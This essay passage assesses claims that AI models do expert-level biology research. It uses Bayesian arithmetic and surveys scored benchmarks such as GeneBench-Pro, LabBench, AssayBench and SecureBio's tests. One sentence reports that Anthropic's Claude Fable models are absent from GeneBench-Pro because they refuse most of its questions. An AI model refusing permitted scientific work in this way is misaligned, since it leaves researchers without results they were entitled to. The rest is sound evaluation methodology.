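Suppose a reader starts with even odds on whether GPT-5 Pro understands this biology or is making an informed guess. If it understands, it has a 90% chance of calling the experiment correctly. If a guesser would be right half the time, then after a correct call the probability of understanding is

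(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 64%.

Now suppose that the literature and the PD-1 figure let a guesser succeed 80% of the time. The same correct call gives

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%.

The reader's confidence is still close to 50%. More correct predictions would raise it, but only slowly if they were all this easy. Reaching 90% would take four independent correct predictions in a row if guessers succeed half the time, and nineteen if they succeed 80% of the time.

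The 80% is a guess, and the dose problem is a reason to put it lower. Someone could estimate it by giving immunologists the same figure and the same question without telling them the result. "Guessing" may also be a slightly unfair word, since an expert who predicted better killing after reading Sukumar's paper would be making legitimate use of knowledge. But that would not show that the expert could predict the result of an experiment when the literature contained no relevant evidence or misleading evidence.

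Getting a more specific prediction right would be much stronger evidence. If understanding gives a 60% chance of predicting the full pattern, with no gain at 24 hours and a clear one at 72, and guessing gives only a 15% chance, then one success would raise the probability of understanding from 50% to 80%. GPT-5 Pro's published output already includes that prediction, and if Unutmaz released the killing data for each time point, other immunologists could score it.

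## What scored evaluations show about models and biology research

Even if all of Unutmaz's cases held up, they would not show how often the models get this kind of work right. A well-designed scored evaluation can measure this. Its designers fix the tasks before anyone has seen an answer, so nobody can pick only the questions the model happened to do well on. They count every attempt, including the failures. Careful designers also give the same tasks to human experts for comparison. If grading takes judgment, they don't let the graders know whether a person or a model wrote each answer, or which model it was.

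Blinding would be easy to add to work like Unutmaz's. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), fifteen experts in medicine, data science and related fields graded reports that several AI systems had written from the same data. The reports were labeled with random letters, so the graders did not know which system had written which report. They also did not know what hypotheses the study was testing or what the other graders thought. Among other things, they estimated how much of each report an expert would keep in a revision. All the reports came from AI systems, so the study compares the systems only with each other. For the T-cell puzzle, immunologists could blindly grade GPT-5 Pro's explanation alongside explanations from other immunologists who had seen the same figure.

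Most of the evaluations below have no human scores. That limits what they can show, whether for Unutmaz or against him.

### Analysing data

In June 2026 OpenAI released GeneBench-Pro, a set of 129 problems in genetics and related fields. Each problem gives a model messy data and a question, but no method for answering it.

Li and Ho (2026), in *GeneBench-Pro*, describe a problem about a recessive disease, which a child can inherit only if both parents carry a faulty copy of the gene. One partner has tested negative. The model has to work out the risk to the child, which is

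(chance that the tested partner is a carrier anyway) × (chance that the other partner is a carrier) × 1/4.

The multiplication is trivial, but the first two numbers are harder to find. The test misses one type of mutation more often in people of African ancestry, and some signals in the data look like that mutation but aren't. The laboratory also tested only an unrepresentative subset of the potential partners. A model that overlooks any of these problems will produce a plausible but wrong answer. The correct values are 3.96% for the first number and 0.277% for the child's risk.

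Li and Ho simulated all the data for GeneBench-Pro's fixed set of problems, so they know the right answers and a script can do the grading. Standard models made ten attempts at each problem, and models in Pro mode made five. Every attempt counted except the fewer than 1% that failed for technical reasons. Eleven outside specialists reviewed 82 of the problems, but no human experts took the test. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026), the reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours, but they did not measure how often the expert would get it right.

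OpenAI's models improved quickly:

| Model | Average pass rate | Problems it never solved | Problems it solved in at least half its attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.9% | 77.5% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.9% | 67.4% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 64.3% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.7% | 45.7% | 30.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31.5% in Pro mode, while the best model from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 16.0%. OpenAI built the test and benefits when its own models lead, but it also used its models to make the problems harder, which could have put them at a disadvantage.

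A model can make most individual choices correctly and still have a pass rate of 28.7%. The typical problem has six points at which a plausible wrong choice ruins the answer, and there is no partial credit. A model that made each of six choices correctly 80% of the time, independently, would pass about 26% of the time (0.8⁶).

The failures cluster on certain problems, which is more worrying. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same 28.7% chance on every problem, it would have failed all ten attempts on only about 3% of them. It actually failed all ten on nearly 46%. The model is fairly dependable on some problems but fails repeatedly on others that look similar, so a scientist who sees it solve one problem learns little about whether it will solve the next.

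Li and Ho found that when the models went wrong, they had often detected a warning sign in the data but only cleaned up the affected part, when they should have changed the whole analysis. Lex Flagel, a data scientist who reviewed some of the problems, thought the agents "aren't cautious enough about data issues".

OpenAI argues that unreliable models can still be worth using because an attempt costs several dollars, while an expert's time costs thousands. But a laboratory saves nothing if it has to redo the analysis to check the answer.

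The newest scores are higher. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports GeneBench-Pro scores of 37.1% for the new model and 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score differs from the June figure, so the two September scores can be fairly compared only with each other. Anthropic's Claude Fable models are missing because they refuse most of the questions.

When Unutmaz wrote in November 2025 that GPT-5 Pro had "perfectly analyzed the data", ordinary GPT-5 was scoring below 5% on the original GeneBench. This supports critics who doubted that models of that period could analyse data as experts do. But he had given GPT-5 Pro a finished figure and a description of the experiment, and interpreting these is far easier than starting from raw files. GeneBench-Pro also contains little cellular immunology. The 2025 scores are not evidence against a 2026 model, and the 2026 scores do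 not strengthen the evidence he had in 2025.

A newer test is closer to what Unutmaz did. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks, in November 2026. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) ("The AI scientist's last hurdle") reports that OpenAI built it with Ligo, an enzyme-design company, from real gels, bacterial plates, microscope images and instrument readings. OpenAI used raw material because images chosen for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of daily work. The tidy flow cytometry figure that Unutmaz uploaded may leave it out too.

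### Improving a laboratory procedure

One of the main complaints about Idea #9 was that nobody had tested it. Scientists did test GPT-5's proposals in OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025). OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, asked the model to improve a standard procedure for getting bacteria to copy a piece of DNA. Scientists carried out the changes it proposed, and the results went into the next prompt. The prompts followed a fixed form, and the scientists gave the model no guidance beyond answering its clarifying questions.

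The final procedure worked many times better than the standard one, and three repeat experiments confirmed the improvement. One simple change produced most of the gain, and a more inventive idea, which OpenAI believes is new, produced a smaller part.

In the first screening, the scientists measured each variant only once. OpenAI also reported that many of the eight best showed smaller effects when retested, a result that a case report would probably have left out. The drop is a small example of the selection problem, and the retest corrected for it.

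The study did not include human experts doing the same job. A skilled molecular biologist, given the same number of rounds and told to ignore convenience, might have done as well or better. The standard procedure is also a weak baseline, because its makers wanted it to be simple as well as effective. OpenAI does not expect the more inventive method to replace the standard procedure for most purposes. Miles Wang, who worked on the study at OpenAI, called the result a novel improvement but "not a foundational breakthrough in molecular biology" in Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work*.

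The study supports Unutmaz on one point, that a model available in 2025 could propose something apparently new that worked. This is the third of the four senses of "expert-level", without the comparison to experts. The conditions also favoured the model, since each round of experiments took only a day or two, compared with more than two weeks for Unutmaz's T cells.

### Answering specialist questions

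Unutmaz's claim about knowledge of the literature has the best support, some of it from outside OpenAI. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models before their release, uses fixed sets of questions that require expert knowledge of biology. One pre-release model scored higher than all the human experts whose scores SecureBio has collected.

The results were strong but less conclusive on the organisation's longer tasks, which require a model to carry out work on a computer. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found the model highly capable on all its biology tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI's November flagship, but reported "mixed changes" from earlier models and no step change.

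SecureBio tests whether a model could help someone misuse biology, so its questions are not a representative sample of immunology, and they have known answers. Still, SecureBio stated its task and measure and compared the model with specialists, and the model outscored them. Skeptics who deny that current models have expert-level knowledge of biology are arguing against the best available evidence.

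LifeSciBench, another OpenAI test, covers a wider range of work. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* reports that models were relatively strongest at scientific synthesis, communication and structured interpretation, which fits the pattern in Unutmaz's own cases. A response passes if it reaches 70% on the grading criteria for its task. In September OpenAI reported 60.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 59.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not say in the table whether these were pass rates or average scores.

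### Proposing hypotheses

Immunologists have also evaluated AI hypotheses on almost the same subject as Idea #9. *BioDisco* (2025) describes an AI system that generates hypotheses. Its developers gave it the topic of T-cell exhaustion in lung cancer, and four immunology experts consistently gave the results high scores. The experts judged most of the ideas plausible and practical to test, though a few had limited novelty or relied on complex, unvalidated connections.

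So Unutmaz's reaction to o1-pro was probably not just that of a fan. *CrossTrace* (2026) also supports this. The researcher who built it first rated 30 of its model's hypotheses alone and gave them an average of 3.2 out of 5. Three independent specialists then rated 15 hypotheses in a blinded evaluation and gave a higher average of 3.84 for overall quality. They rated the biomedical hypotheses highest, at 4.33.

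Neither result shows that the hypotheses are at expert level. Without human-written hypotheses rated alongside them, it is unclear whether an immunologist's ideas would also score 4.33, or whether raters give 4 to anything competent. Adding raters also doesn't resolve the critics' original objection to Idea #9, which was that a rating only measures how good an idea looks.

*When AI Does Science* (2025) is an outside audit of Kosmos, an AI system designed to do research on its own. The auditors checked three of its hypotheses about radiation biology against data from cells and patients. They tested one reported correlation with null simulations, which show how often a pattern that strong appears when there is no real relationship. They found both promise and pitfalls, and warned that with these systems "fluency can seem like thoughtful reasoning". Three hypotheses are too few to give a success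 rate, so the audit is only weak evidence for or against Unutmaz's claims. But testing hypotheses against data is the right method, and he could apply it to his own ideas.

A report on a much newer model is more negative. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes an exercise in which OpenAI invited two leading pandemic scientists to see whether GPT-6.2 Astra could come up with novel biological threats. They used short, open-ended prompts and reported that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative ways. It would be inconsistent to accept this report and dismiss Unutmaz's, because both are the impressions of very few experts, with no published count of attempts. The prompts may also explain much of the disagreement, since Unutmaz's prompt for Idea #9 was long, detailed and full of suggestions.

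### Choosing and predicting experiments

Unutmaz now uses models to decide which experiments to run. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests that skill directly. (It is a different benchmark from LAB-Bench, which dates from 2024.) Reilly, Damon and McKinnon work at Gamow Labs, a start-up, and built 20 tasks from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. The model sees everything the laboratory knew at the time and must choose the next step. The score depends on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory actually decided.

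GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. With one attempt at each of 20 tasks, the margin of error is about seven or eight points either way. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right one to run next. When the researchers added a one-sentence hint, the models' answers showed that they already had the relevant knowledge.

That finding fits Unutmaz's experience better than it fits some of his conclusions. An immunologist with 35 years in the field puts hints into a prompt without noticing, but his hypothetical 19-year-old would often lack the experience to supply them.

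LabBench is decent evidence that models choose experiments badly without help, but it doesn't show how far they are below an expert. Reilly and colleagues write that only human experts choose experiments reliably today, but they published scores only for models. The answer key is what one laboratory did, so another good laboratory might lose points for choosing differently. Reilly and colleagues also reworked tasks that a model passed too easily, which pushes the scores down.

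Predicting results is a separate skill. In *AssayBench* (2026), models had to list the 100 genes most likely to stand out in an experiment. The benchmark compares them with an unusually good baseline, a simple method that picks genes by how often they have turned up for that type of outcome. Because this method involves no reasoning about the cell, it provides the comparison with informed guessing that the CAR-T prediction needed.

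On the main test, Gemini 3 Pro and the simple method each got about 22 of their 100 genes right, and GPT-5.4 got about 20. On a second measure, which gives more credit for putting the right genes near the top, the models scored slightly higher than the simple method, with 0.157 for Gemini and 0.147 for GPT-5.4 against its 0.133. On a further group of experiments, Gemini got 23 genes right and the simple method got 19. So these models had a little skill beyond knowing which genes are popular. This goes against Unutmaz's broader claims about simulating experiments, at least for models from before the summer of 2026. However, listing a hundred genes is harder than predicting whether treated T cells will kill better, and AssayBench has no scores from human experts to show how much harder.

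OpenAI has since built Bio-Probe, which is closer to the kind of test needed to support Unutmaz's claim. According to Turner, it uses 21 results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and have not made public. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then gives the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. The results are held out, as Unutmaz's CAR-T result was, but there are 21 of them and OpenAI chose them for the test. Turner does not report a score.

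Twenty-one is still a small number. Someone flipping a coin would get 15 or more right about 4% of the time, so a score of 15 would be reasonable evidence of skill. But suppose a well-read guesser is right 80% of the time, the figure used earlier for the CAR-T prediction. That guesser would get at least 20 right about 6% of the time, so even a model that made only one mistake would be hard to distinguish from the guesser.

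Asking for probabilities helps because it shows how sure the model was. These are commonly graded with the Brier score, the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the experiment supports the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25. If 80% of the experiments support their hypotheses, answering 80% every time scores 0.16, and a model has to beat that to show that it can distinguish the experiments that support their hypotheses from those that don't.

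The probabilities should also be calibrated, which means that when a model gives experiments a 10% chance of supporting the hypothesis, about one in ten of them should support it.
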